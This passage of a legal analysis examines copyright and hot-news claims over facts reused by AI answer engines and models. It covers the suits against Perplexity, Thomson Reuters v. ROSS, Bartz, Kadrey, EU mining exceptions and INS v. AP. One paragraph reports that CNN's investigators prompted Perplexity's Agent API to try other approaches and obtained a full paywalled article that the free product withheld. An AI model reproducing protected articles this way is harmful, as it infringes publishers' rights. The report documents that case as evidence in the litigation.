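Whether or not Sag is right, the decision does little to help newspapers. Martin made up the marriage, so it is part of what he wrote. A newspaper presents the events in its stories as fact, so it cannot claim the same protection for them.

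Publishers of factual material can still sue over AI outputs that copy their wording. In December 2025 Judge Stein ruled in a suit against OpenAI by Ziff Davis, which owns technology sites including CNET and PCMag. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, reads the ruling as confirming that a claim over infringing outputs can survive an early motion to dismiss.

### The suits against Perplexity

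CNN's suit, filed on 28 May 2026, is one of several against Perplexity. In CNN's *Cable News Network, Inc. v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the complaint that opened the case, there are five counts:

1. Perplexity infringed copyright by copying CNN's work to feed its products.
2. It infringed again in the answers those products gave.
3. If users are the ones who infringe through those answers, Perplexity is liable for inducing them or for profiting from what they do.
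4. It diluted CNN's trademarks and falsely suggested a connection with CNN.
5. It infringed those trademarks by attaching them to material CNN never produced.

CNN's lawyers generated outputs from Perplexity and, that same month, printed them beside CNN's articles, with the matching text in red. When asked about a chemical tank in California that had forced 50,000 people from their homes, Perplexity's chatbot returned verbatim passages from CNN's report, though the prompt did not mention CNN. Perplexity's Comet browser reproduced an entire subscriber-only CNN article.

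CNN also compared how Perplexity's free and paid products handled the same article, about people who had partied with Jeffrey Epstein. The free search engine would not provide the full text but offered "a detailed summary" or a short excerpt. The Agent API, a pay-per-use interface for software developers, returned the entire article. The investigators had told it to try other approaches if it could not get a substantial part of the text, and Perplexity may argue that few customers would write such a prompt. CNN treats the contrast as proof of wilful infringement. It at least suggests that Perplexity can stop a product from providing a full article.

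Perplexity responded to CNN's suit by saying, "You can't copyright facts." That is true, but it doesn't address CNN's side-by-side examples, which all show verbatim copying. It would be a good response to a complaint about the free product's detailed summary if that summary resembled the Center's bullet points. CNN also alleges in general terms that Perplexity closely paraphrases its work, but it gives no side-by-side examples of this.

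A summary does not infringe copyright just because it can replace the original article. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government said the newspapers suing Perplexity are treating its summaries as an economic replacement for their product, and the summaries may well be one. But the abstract that used nearly all of a Nikkei article's facts could also have replaced the article for many readers, and it was lawful.

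The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued Perplexity in December 2025. In April 2026 Perplexity asked the court to dismiss their claims that its outputs directly infringe copyright, arguing that the newspapers had failed to allege an infringing output for "nearly every asserted copyright", according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims by Chicago Tribune* (2026). If courts follow the Nikkei case and compare each article with its own summary, this could be a serious obstacle for a publisher with thousands of articles, because the publisher cannot see the answers that users receive. Perplexity also argued that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, rules out holding it responsible for infringement by its users. The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity cannot blame users for what its own system writes, according to Law360's running record of the case,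 *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025).

In August 2025 Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the *New York Post* defeated Perplexity's attempt to have their case dismissed or moved to California. *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the decision depended on whether the New York court had jurisdiction, so the ruling does not help determine whether an AI summary copies expression or only facts.

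Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary company, Merriam-Webster, sued Perplexity in September 2025 for copyright and trademark infringement. Reference publishers have weaker claims over summaries than newspapers do. Most of what an encyclopedia entry contains has been public knowledge for years, and a short definition may have so few possible wordings that the merger doctrine leaves it without copyright protection. Their claim is stronger when an answer follows the wording of a long entry.

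### Three summaries of the scoop

Suppose the newspaper's story about the lead tests opens with a grandmother mixing baby formula at her kitchen tap. It then goes back two years to the meeting where water officials agreed to hide bad results, gives the count of 212, and ends with the grandmother buying bottled water. One sentence reads, "They filed each failure in a corner of the spreadsheet that nobody else had any reason to visit."

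An answer engine could reply to a question about the city's water in one line: "The city concealed 212 failed lead tests, according to the newspaper." The newspaper would have no claim, for the same reasons Rural lost in *Feist*.

A fuller answer might list a dozen facts in date order, in plain sentences such as "Officials recorded failed tests on a separate sheet and left them out of public reports." It could include the meeting, the officials' names, the count and the grandmother. This would still be lawful under both the Nikkei case and Judge Stein's ruling, although the reader would have the whole story and little reason to open the newspaper's page.

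The engine might instead begin with a grandmother preparing a baby's bottle at her sink, go back two years, and continue: "They put each failed test in a part of the spreadsheet that no one else had cause to open." If it followed the article this closely through to the bottled water at the end, it would infringe as Comline did. The grandmother and the spreadsheet are facts, but the newspaper chose to begin and end with her and wrote the sentence that the engine reworded.

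Liability therefore starts somewhere between the list and the close paraphrase, and depends on how closely the engine follows the newspaper's sentences rather than on how many facts it gives. A close paraphrase of only the opening paragraph would be a hard case, because it would resemble the Nikkei abstract that the judges barely cleared. A judge could also reasonably decide either way on a list in the engine's own words that began and ended with the grandmother, because it would copy some of the newspaper's structure.

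If the newspaper won, it would get money for that summary and some control over later ones. Nikkei received $10,000 for each infringed article and an order against further infringing abstracts, but the appeals court narrowed the order to cover only the "copyrighted elements" of its articles. Comline could still sell the same facts in new sentences, and an answer engine could do the same.

The magazine could have a stronger claim than the newspaper because its reviews consist largely of analysis, which *Wainwright* protects. An AI summary that retraced a reviewer's reasoning about why a quiet machine deserved to beat a faster one would be easier to attack than a summary of the newspaper's lead story. Merely naming the winner would still not infringe. These cases don't help the firm, because a bearing's diameter contains no prose to paraphrase.

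## Copying whole works to learn the facts in them

An answer engine that reports the 212 failed lead tests in its own words uses none of the newspaper's expression in its answer. But it must first copy the whole story, because a computer has to load a page to take even one number from it. A developer that trains a model on the story copies it several times.

The US Copyright Act gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work, and it has no general exception for copies that no human reads. Someone who gathered a fact but has no claim over it may therefore have a claim over the copy of their work that an AI company made to extract the fact. The company's usual defence is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. They tend to favour uses they call transformative,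 which serve a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

### Copying to reach what nobody owns

The leading American case on this kind of copying is *Sega v. Accolade* (1992). Accolade wanted its video games to run on Sega's Genesis console without a licence from Sega, so its engineers printed out the code from three Sega cartridges and compared the printouts to find what every game needed to start. The federal appeals court for the western states held that such copies can infringe even if the finished product does not. It excused Accolade's copies because the company had a legitimate reason to study the code and no other way to reach the unprotected parts. A ruling against Accolade would have given Sega a monopoly over working methods without a patent, which the Supreme Court had refused to Selden's heir in *Baker v. Selden*. The appeals court also gave little weight to the sales Sega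 might lose, since Accolade's games would take them by fair competition.

Google later scanned more than 20 million library books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The federal appeals court in New York ruled in 2015 that this was fair use. In the court's opinion, Judge Leval imagined a student who needs the year in which Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds "1921" in a snippet, and no longer needs the book. The author loses a reader, but Leval wrote that copyright does not protect against that loss because the student took only a historical fact.

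Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey built a general theory on cases like these in *Fair Learning* (2021). They argue that judges should ask what the copier wants from the work. A developer teaching a car to recognise stop signs needs thousands of photographs for the facts about stop signs, not for any photographer's lighting or framing, so they think its copying should usually be fair use. They add that no developer could find and pay the owners of millions of works when each work is worth almost nothing to it. They are less comfortable with a system built to imitate one singer's songs, because its developer wants the expression in them.

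This theory only partly fits language models. Training works word by word, so the software uses the reporter's wording even when the developer cares only about the lead tests. The developer also wants the model to write well, which the model learns from other people's prose.

### Thomson Reuters v. ROSS

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a system that answered lawyers' plain-English questions with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. ROSS hoped to replace Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors add headnotes above each opinion that briefly state the points of law the judge decided. The editors generally follow the court's language, keep to the essential facts, and try to stay under 800 characters.

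Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how the headnotes got into ROSS's training data. ROSS hired LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The software learned from the labels which passages answer which questions. Writers at LegalEase and a subcontractor used thousands of headnotes because they were "an easy way" to frame questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

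If a headnote reads, "A landlord's duty to repair a stair begins when he learns of the defect," the memo might ask, "Does a landlord's duty to repair a stair begin when he learns of the defect?" A lawyer using ROSS would see a paragraph from a judge's opinion, not the headnote or the question.

Thomson Reuters sued, and ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the case (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). Judge Bibas at first left the main questions to a jury, but in February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). ROSS's own expert had found that the memo questions resembled 2,830 headnotes more closely than they resembled the opinions. The judge compared the texts himself and found that for 2,243 of those headnotes, no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

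On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling. It was the first American appeals court to decide whether training an AI system on copyrighted text is fair use. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case".

#### Originality and merger

ROSS argued that nobody could own a headnote because nobody owns the law it states. The appeals judges disagreed, finding that the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark". Bibas had found that spark in the editor's work of deciding which points in a long opinion matter and cutting away the rest, much as a sculptor cuts away marble. He saw it even in a headnote that quotes the judge word for word. He also held that merger did not apply, because a point of law can be put in many ways.

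Dave Hansen, in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the appeals court also got merger wrong. A group of legal technology companies had argued in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025) that merger rules out copyright in an individual headnote. Westlaw's own guidelines support their argument, because an editor who must be accurate, brief and close to the court's language has few sentences to choose from, and anyone else summarising the same holding would probably write something similar.

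The best answer is that the judge kept only the 2,243 headnotes whose wording departed from the opinion, so each rule had been stated in at least two ways. Two is still few, though, and the objection seems right for the shortest headnotes and weaker for long ones. The ruling should worry anyone who wants facts to stay free, because a court that sees many ways to state a rule about stairs could also see many ways to write "The city hid 212 failed lead tests". The newspaper still wouldn't own the finding, but a developer could no longer treat the sentence as free to copy.

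#### Fair use

Bibas decided two of the four fair use factors for each side. ROSS won on the nature of the work, because headnotes are not very creative, and on the amount taken, because its users never saw the headnotes. Thomson Reuters won on purpose and on market effect, which Bibas thought the most important. The Third Circuit also ruled against ROSS, a would-be direct competitor that had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose". ROSS had advertised its service against Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched to ROSS.

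At the June hearing (transcript in Third Circuit 2026), ROSS's lawyer relied on *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the same court had decided two months earlier. Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reports the court's holding that a website was likely to win its fair use defence for copying privately written building codes. ROSS argued that headnotes, like the codes, contain the law. But a builder who must obey a code needs its exact words, whereas ROSS already had the law in its ten million opinions. Unlike Accolade, which had no other way to get the information it needed, ROSS copied the headnotes because that was easier than writing its own questions.

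The court also counted lost licensing income as a harm. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court's finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes, and the court did not require proof that it had sold training licences to others. Mills's conclusion that training is never fair where such a market exists or is emerging goes too far, because the court weighed this harm together with direct competition between two products that did the same job.

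#### How far the ruling reaches

The Third Circuit stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in pending suits to test the court's reasoning. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling should concern those defendants.

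Some of the court's reasoning should apply to other AI systems. ROSS lost even though its output contained nothing that Thomson Reuters had written, so a developer cannot defend its training copies merely by showing that its answers contain no copied text. The licensing point applies more strongly to news, since AI companies already pay some publishers. The finding on purpose is harder to apply to chatbots. ROSS's system only returned existing passages, while a chatbot writes new text on almost any subject, which gives its developer a stronger claim to a new purpose. An answer engine that uses today's newspaper to report today's news is closer to ROSS than to a general chatbot.

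### Bartz, Kadrey and the flood of competing works

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already ruled on generative models, within two days of each other in June 2025. Both found that the training was fair use, but their reasons conflict.

Authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned printed ones. They did not claim that its model, Claude, had given users copies of their books. In the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge Alsup held that training was fair use, as was scanning the books Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright* notes that he called the training "spectacularly" transformative. The authors had also complained that Claude would produce a mass of rival books, which Alsup compared to complaining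 about schools that teach children to write. Anthropic then settled for about $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the deal covers only past liability for pirated works, so the payment is for how Anthropic got the books, not for what its model learned from them.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Chhabria thought Alsup had dismissed the most important question, the effect on the market. A model trained on books can produce huge numbers of rival books far faster than a person can, and together these can take the original's buyers without copying a sentence. Chhabria called this market dilution and said that in many cases it would make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered no real evidence of it. Chhabria rejected their claim for lost training licences as circular, since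 an owner has a right to sell such a licence only if the use is not already fair. The Third Circuit has now counted that kind of loss against ROSS, so American courts disagree on the point.

#### Is dilution a payment for facts?

One of Chhabria's examples was a model trained on biographies of Lyndon Johnson that could write new ones. He expected readers to keep buying the most famous biography but stop buying the lesser-known ones. Johnson's dates, votes and quarrels are facts, however, so a human author could read every existing biography, write another from the facts in them, and take all their buyers without infringing copyright. Under the dilution theory, the developer is liable for the same lost sales because its software had to copy the books to read them.

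There is a case for treating a developer that copies a book differently from a person who reads it. The developer needs an excuse for making the copy, and everything the copying led to can fairly be considered in deciding whether to excuse it. The model also learned how to write biographies, as well as what happened to Johnson, so part of the competition comes from what it learned from the authors' prose.

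The digital rights group EFF criticized the theory before Chhabria ruled, after the U.S. Copyright Office proposed it in a draft report. In a post that Techdirt republished as *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, EFF objects that the theory blames training for what users later do with a model, lacks precedent, and counts ordinary competition as harm. EFF also calls the harm speculative, arguing that readers who love Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels will not settle for just any AI-generated romance.

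That last objection is strong for novels but weak for facts. A shopper looking for the best air purifier doesn't care who wrote the answer, and any accurate statement of a bearing's diameter can replace any other. Dilution is therefore easiest to prove for factual writing, where copyright has the strongest reason to ignore it. Chhabria suggested that news might be more vulnerable to dilution than books.

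For factual works, then, the theory in effect largely pays for facts, unless judges combine it with Leval's rule and don't count readers who went elsewhere only for a fact. Judges would then have to work out how many readers left for the facts and how many for the writing, and it is hard to see what evidence could show that. The theory also pays the wrong people, because it gives a claim to whoever owns the copied text. A blog that rewrote the lead-test story in ten minutes would have a claim, as would the newspaper that spent seven months on it.

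### Opting out in Europe, and Japan's broader rule

European Union law has specific copyright exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. Directive 2019/790 has two for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and a contract cannot remove this right. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works to mine them for any purpose, including profit, and keep the copies as long as the mining requires, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, in machine-readable form if the work is online. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

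The opt-out lets a European publisher refuse permission to mine its material or sell that permission. But only the owner of a protected work or database has rights to reserve. The directive's preamble says that nobody needs permission to mine mere facts or data that copyright does not protect.

German courts have done much to settle what the exceptions mean. A photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION, a nonprofit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a free dataset of images and captions. A notice in ordinary English on the picture agency's website prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception and suggested that plain English might count as machine-readable. In December 2025 the appeals court there upheld the result and held that Article 4 also covered the download, because software in 2021 could not have reliably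 acted on such a notice. The same notice might be effective today, because models now read English well.

The exceptions cover analysis, and a Munich court held in November 2025 that analysis does not include memorising. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs almost exactly. The court found that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics and that Article 4 did not excuse them. The ruling does not help people who gather facts, because on the court's reasoning the exception permits a model to state the 212 failed tests in new words. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice, in *Like Company v. Google*, whether Article 4 covers training a chatbot.

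Japan allows more copying. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, permits copying when the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work, and it lists data analysis as an example. It covers commercial developers and has no opt-out. This comes close to writing Lemley and Casey's argument into law. The exception does not apply where copying would unreasonably harm the owner. The Japanese government's usual example is copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis instead of buying it. This resembles the Third Circuit's point about licensing, but it applies only to products already on the market.

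### If training needed a licence

If American courts, or a publisher's opt-out in Europe, required developers to get permission before training on a protected text, the newspaper could refuse or charge, and it could ask to be named in the model's answers as part of the price. But it would have little bargaining power, because the developer could cheaply license another paper's retelling of the finding, and the model could still learn the figure of 212 from that.

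The newspaper has a more promising claim over retrieval, because four minutes after publication its own page is the only source the answer engine can copy. The U.S. Copyright Office also considers retrieving news articles to summarise them less likely to be transformative. The newspaper could cite ROSS and argue that the engine is a rival serving the same readers, while the engine's operator could cite Leval and argue that those readers only wanted a fact. No American appeals court has yet decided between these arguments. A win would give the newspaper real control over the scoop during the hours when the scoop earns money.

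The magazine would do better from training licences. Its reviews are full of analysis, and a developer that wants a model to reason about air purifiers can use the arguments as well as the ranking. But if the developer wants only the winner's name, it can find that in the manufacturer's advertisements.

The firm gains least in the United States. If its table is as unoriginal as Rural's directory, a developer needs no licence to copy it. If the firm has a thin copyright in its choice of parts, the developer will answer that it wanted only the numbers, as Accolade wanted only the start-up code. The firm can reply that Accolade had no other way to get what it needed, whereas the developer could spend $400,000 a year reading and checking the manufacturers' sheets, just as ROSS could have used the opinions. That argument would make the developer pay for the firm's labour, which copyright may not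 do under *Feist*, and a court that noticed this would probably reject it.

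## The hot-news claim and its elements

American state law may give a newspaper a claim to the facts in its scoop where copyright gives it none. This claim, hot-news misappropriation, is brought against a competitor that free-rides on freshly gathered, time-sensitive facts. A competitor free-rides when it sells facts that someone else paid to gather as though it had gathered them itself. The claim dates to the U.S. Supreme Court's *International News Service v. The Associated Press* (1918), a dispute between two news agencies over reports from the First World War.

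### War news from a bulletin board

The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of about 950 daily newspapers that shared the cost of gathering news, some $3.5 million a year. The International News Service (INS) sold news to about 400 papers and spent more than $2 million a year. The two agencies had long taken tips from each other's published news and checked them independently. Epstein (2011), in *The Protection of "Hot News"*, describes this as a stable custom, kept up partly by fear of retaliation. It broke down in the autumn of 1916, when the British and French stopped INS from gathering war news in their countries. AP could hardly help INS, because the British and French might then have shut AP out too.

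AP's members posted the latest news on public bulletin boards and printed it in early editions. INS staff in New York read both and telegraphed the news to INS customers, often after rewriting it. Because New York is three hours ahead of California, an INS paper in the west could print an AP story as early as the local AP paper, and occasionally earlier. AP had not claimed copyright in its dispatches, saying that it sent out too many each day, so it had to persuade the Court that taking the facts was wrong in itself.

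Justice Pitney, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, accepted that nobody owns the news, which he called "the history of the day", and that the first person to report an event gets no exclusive right to spread it. AP had no rights in published news against the public, so anyone who bought a paper could pass on its contents for free. But he held that AP had a "quasi property" right against a competitor selling news in the same market. INS was "endeavoring to reap where it has not sown", and if everyone could do that, he reasoned, gathering news would pay so little that the service would stop.

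Pitney said his rule only postponed a rival's use of the news. The rule also didn't bar the custom of using a rival's story as a tip. A rival of the newspaper could read that the city hid 212 failed lead tests, send its own reporter to check the records, and publish what the reporter found.

Justice Holmes, joined by Justice McKenna, saw no property in the news and thought INS's wrong was to mislead readers. In ordinary unfair trade, a seller passes off his own goods as a rival's. INS did the reverse by presenting AP's news as its own, and where the AP paper came out later, readers would think AP had taken the story from INS. Holmes would have barred INS from publishing AP's news for some hours after AP did, unless it expressly credited AP. Pitney agreed that INS had deceived readers, but thought the deception only made the wrong worse.

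Justice Brandeis dissented, although he called the injustice "obvious". He wrote that knowledge becomes "free as the air to common use" once its finder has voluntarily told others. He added that competitors lawfully profit from one another's efforts all the time, as when a manufacturer follows a pioneer into a new market. He also worried about the readers of the 400 INS papers, who had done nothing wrong and might have had no other prompt source of war news.

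Brandeis argued that a legislature, unlike judges, could investigate such facts. The legislature might leave news free for others to use, as a Senate committee had recommended in 1884 when it rejected a bill to protect newspapers' contents for eight hours. It might allow damages but no injunction, or grant an injunction only to agencies that supplied every paper at reasonable rates. Pitney's rule gives the news gatherer control for a few hours, Holmes's gives it credit, and the damages Brandeis described would give it payment.

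### From federal law to state law

Other judges soon limited the ruling. In 1929 Judge Learned Hand refused to extend it to a silk maker whose rival had copied its patterns, even though the maker wanted protection for only one fashion season. In 1938 the Supreme Court held in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that federal courts could not make general common law, and Pitney's ruling lost its force as precedent. State courts could still adopt the idea, and New York's applied it broadly. In 1950 one of them protected the Metropolitan Opera against a company that recorded the opera's radio broadcasts and sold the recordings, relying on a principle that covered "any form of commercial immorality".

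Section 301 of the Copyright Act of 1976 is a further obstacle because it preempts, or cancels, state claims equivalent to copyright. Judge Winter (1997) explained in *NBA v. Motorola, Inc.* that a state claim fails if the plaintiff's work is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim forbids the same acts as copyright does, such as copying and distribution. A newspaper article is plainly the kind of work copyright covers. On Winter's reasoning, the facts in it count as part of the work for this test, although copyright does not protect them, because otherwise a state could give newspapers ownership of facts that Congress had left free.

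A state claim survives if the plaintiff must prove an extra element besides copying. A House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act said that states should be able to act against a competitor's "consistent pattern of unauthorized appropriation" of the facts in hot news. Besides cases like AP's, it mentioned updates from scientific, business and financial databases. Winter concluded that a narrow version of AP's claim had survived, but that the "commercial immorality" version had not, because calling copying immoral does not add an extra element.

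### Basketball scores

Winter's case concerned SportsTrax, a pager that Motorola began selling in January 1996 for about $200. It showed the scores of professional basketball games two or three minutes behind play. Motorola's partner, STATS, employed reporters who followed the games on television or radio and typed in each change. The National Basketball Association (NBA) won a permanent injunction at trial. Winter's court overturned it and limited the hot-news claim to cases with five features:

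1. The plaintiff gathers or generates information at a cost.
2. The information is time-sensitive.
3. The defendant's use of it amounts to free-riding on the plaintiff's efforts.
4. The defendant competes directly with a product or service that the plaintiff offers.
5. If others could free-ride in this way, the plaintiff would have so little incentive to produce the product or service that its existence or quality would be in serious danger.

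According to Winter, the extra elements that save the claim from preemption are the time-sensitive value of the facts, the defendant's free-riding, and the threat, which he restated here as a threat to "the very existence" of the plaintiff's product.

The NBA had no evidence that anyone used SportsTrax as a substitute for attending a game or watching it on television, so the pager did not threaten its main business. SportsTrax would compete with a pager service the NBA was planning. But STATS and Motorola were not free-riding on that service, because STATS paid its own reporters and the two companies ran their own network. Winter added that they would be free-riding if they took scores from the NBA's pager and sent them to their own customers. Anyone who paid to collect scores would then face a rival with lower costs and might never start collecting them.

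STATS's reporters watched the event themselves, while INS read someone else's account of it. A rival paper that obtained the city's water records itself would be in the same position as STATS, even if it got the idea from the newspaper's story.

### Rewritten wire stories

In 2008 AP sued All Headline News, which by AP's account worked much as INS had, but took news from websites instead of bulletin boards. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court rules AP's "hot news" claim can go forward*, AP alleged that the company did no original reporting and hired "poorly paid individuals" to find stories online and rewrite them or copy them whole for publication under its own name. Goldman (2009), in *AP Enforcement Action Against Syndicator Survives Dismissal Motion*, notes that the company also removed the identification of the source.

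In February 2009 Judge Castel refused to dismiss AP's hot-news claim against All Headline News. He first had to choose between New York and Florida law, because nobody had shown that Florida recognised such a claim, and he applied New York's. The parties settled that July, so no court decided whether All Headline News had broken the law. The dispute remains the closest modern parallel to the 1918 case, but the ruling shows only that AP's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

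### Making news and breaking it

Barclays, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year researching companies. Each morning, before the stock market opened, they sent clients reports that recommended buying, holding or selling particular shares. Clients paid for most of these reports indirectly, through the commissions the firms earned when clients who had received a recommendation traded through them.

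Theflyonthewall.com (Fly), a news service with 28 employees, published the recommendations as one-line headlines for subscribers who paid $25 to $50 a month. Each headline gave the company, the rating and the firm that issued it, and subscribers could then trade through any broker. Fly admitted infringing the copyright in 17 reports from which it had copied passages, so the main dispute was over the bare recommendations.

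In 2010 Judge Cote held Fly liable for hot-news misappropriation. She ordered it to hold back any recommendation issued before 9:30 a.m. until 10 a.m., half an hour after the market opened, and any issued later for two hours. A recommendation issued at midnight would have stayed off Fly's site for ten hours.

The federal appeals court in New York reversed that part of her judgment in 2011 in *Barclays Capital Inc. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.* Google and Twitter had urged the judges to abolish the claim, but Judge Sack wrote that the court had to follow the Motorola decision. He treated Winter's five-part list as commentary, however, and followed only the decision's result, that a plaintiff who cannot show free-riding has no claim.

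Sack found no free-riding by Fly. About half its employees worked on collecting recommendations and producing the newsfeed, and he compared their work to that of the reporters at STATS. He also distinguished AP, which had acquired its news by reporting, from the firms, which had created their recommendations through expertise and judgment. In his view, a firm made news when it issued a recommendation, and Fly reported that news.

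Fly's accurate attribution mattered because Pitney had condemned INS for taking AP's news and selling it "as its own". Fly named the firm behind each recommendation. It had good reason to name them because people would pay to learn that Morgan Stanley had changed its opinion of Boeing, but few would pay for the opinion of Fly, which had no reputation as a stock analyst. Sack saw no meaningful difference between Fly's headlines and a newspaper's report of who had won the Tony Awards.

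This reasoning does not make credit a defence to every hot-news claim. Under Pitney's opinion, INS would have lost even if it had named AP. A recommendation is also an unusual fact, because its value depends on who made it. The city's failed lead tests matter regardless of who reports them, and a rival that wrote "according to the newspaper" would still be selling the result of seven months' work. Sack suggested that Fly might be liable if it copied a service that collected recommendations from across the industry, and he thought the facts of the All Headline News case were closer to those of the 1918 case.

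Judge Raggi agreed that the firms should lose, but her reason was that they did not compete directly with Fly. Balganesh (2012), in *The Uncertain Future of "Hot News" Misappropriation After Barclays Capital v. Theflyonthewall.com*, thinks her approach was better. He asks why the law should reward the effort of acquiring information but not the effort of creating it, a question to which the majority had no good answer. The distinction would be awkward for the magazine, whose rankings combine test results that it acquired with scores that it created. Balganesh concludes that the claim can now stand alone in very few situations.

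Plaintiffs also cannot be sure how serious a threat they must prove. Sack noticed that Winter had described it in three ways. He said he might have accepted that Fly and similar services endangered the quality of the firms' research, but perhaps not that they endangered its existence. A newspaper that had cut its investigative staff because of copying could meet the lower standard, but to meet the higher one it might have to show that it was about to stop investigating altogether.

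### Does news-gathering depend on the claim?

Winter dropped Pitney's moral language and relied on the economic argument that gatherers will stop collecting costly facts if rivals can copy them for almost nothing. The same argument supports protecting the firm's table. For news, it also assumes that rivals can copy almost at once and that being first is the gatherer's only reward. It holds only if protecting that lead harms the public less than losing the news would.

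Douglas Baird, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in 1983 that the cost of gathering information is a weak reason to protect it. He thought Pitney's farming metaphor was misleading because any number of people can use the same information, unlike a bushel of wheat. Competition also depends on imitation. The inventor of a new kitchen appliance loses sales when others copy it, but buyers get better and cheaper appliances, and the public gains as long as people still have reason to invent. Some gatherers would bear the cost even without protection, as Rural did with its directory. The NBA has to keep score whether or not it can sell the scores to pager owners.

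Balganesh explains the 1918 ruling by the difficulty of getting newspapers to cooperate, not just by the cost of gathering news. No single newspaper could have paid for AP's service, and members would have had less reason to keep contributing if outsiders could get the news for free. The investment firms had no such joint enterprise to protect. On this view, a newspaper that pays for its own investigation seems to have a weaker claim than a wire service, which is hard to accept when the newspaper suffers the same sort of loss.

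Copying was easy in 1916, yet AP and INS had lived with it. Epstein explains this by reciprocity. Each agency gathered news that the other wanted, so both gained by using each other's news only for tips. That changed when INS lost its sources in Europe. If he is right, custom cannot restrain a company that gathers no news, because the agencies it copies from have nothing to take in return. The case for a legal claim is therefore strongest against a company like All Headline News, at least as AP described it.

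The weakest premise is that being first is the only reward. The investment firms had contracts that barred clients from passing on their reports, technology to trace leaks, and research that could attract business even after the headline was out. Newspapers have subscribers who pay for more than one story. Still, a newspaper may earn most of the revenue from a particular scoop in the first few hours. Epstein would limit the protection to that period and bind only direct competitors. It would end with the news cycle, by which time the facts are available from countless other sources.

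Epstein is willing to call this a property right because he sees no reason why every property right must bind the whole world. He was replying to a 2011 article in which Balganesh argued that talk of property confuses the courts. Balganesh would instead ask whether one competitor had unjustly enriched itself at another's expense. Written Description's *What role does property law occupy in hot news* (2012) reports his view that this approach would also serve the news industry better. Both scholars agree that the Court was right to rule for AP and that the right should hold only between competitors.

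No one knows how much news the claim has produced. Plaintiffs have seldom won with it, and American newspapers kept reporting anyway, but for most of that time they had healthy advertising income and their rivals needed hours to reprint a story. Newspapers later lobbied for a federal hot-news right at Federal Trade Commission hearings. A scholar who took part objected in The Public Domain's *The Next Bad Thing?* that such expansions of rights tend to lack evidence and to enrich established companies.

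The change in Richard Posner's views shows how much depends on the evidence. In 2003 Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote what he called a dirge for the misappropriation doctrine, which he considered too loose to help judges decide which free-riding to forbid. In 2009, with newspapers in financial trouble, he suggested on his blog that the law might have to stop people from paraphrasing articles without consent. That would go much further than Winter's test. The economic argument supports a narrower claim against a competitor that does little news gathering of its own, during the hours when the facts are still scarce, and only if copying endangers the reporting.

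### A delay, damages or credit

Courts have usually enforced the claim by ordering a delay. The order against INS barred it from using AP's news until the commercial value of that news had "passed away". Pitney thought a fixed period for each area might be better, but he had no evidence from which to set one. Judge Cote did set periods, roughly midway between what Fly and the firms had asked for. Her order bound only Fly, although Bloomberg, Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters regularly published the same recommendations. She therefore let Fly ask to be released if the firms did not pursue others. These improvised terms support Brandeis's view that judges are badly placed to design such a right.

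A delay also affects people who never copied anything, and it harms the public most when the news is urgent. Sack observed that the firms wanted a court to help their clients profit at the expense of traders who had not yet heard the recommendation. If a court made a rival paper wait to report the failed lead tests, its readers might go on drinking the water for another morning. They could still hear the news from a neighbour, since Pitney left individuals free to pass it on.

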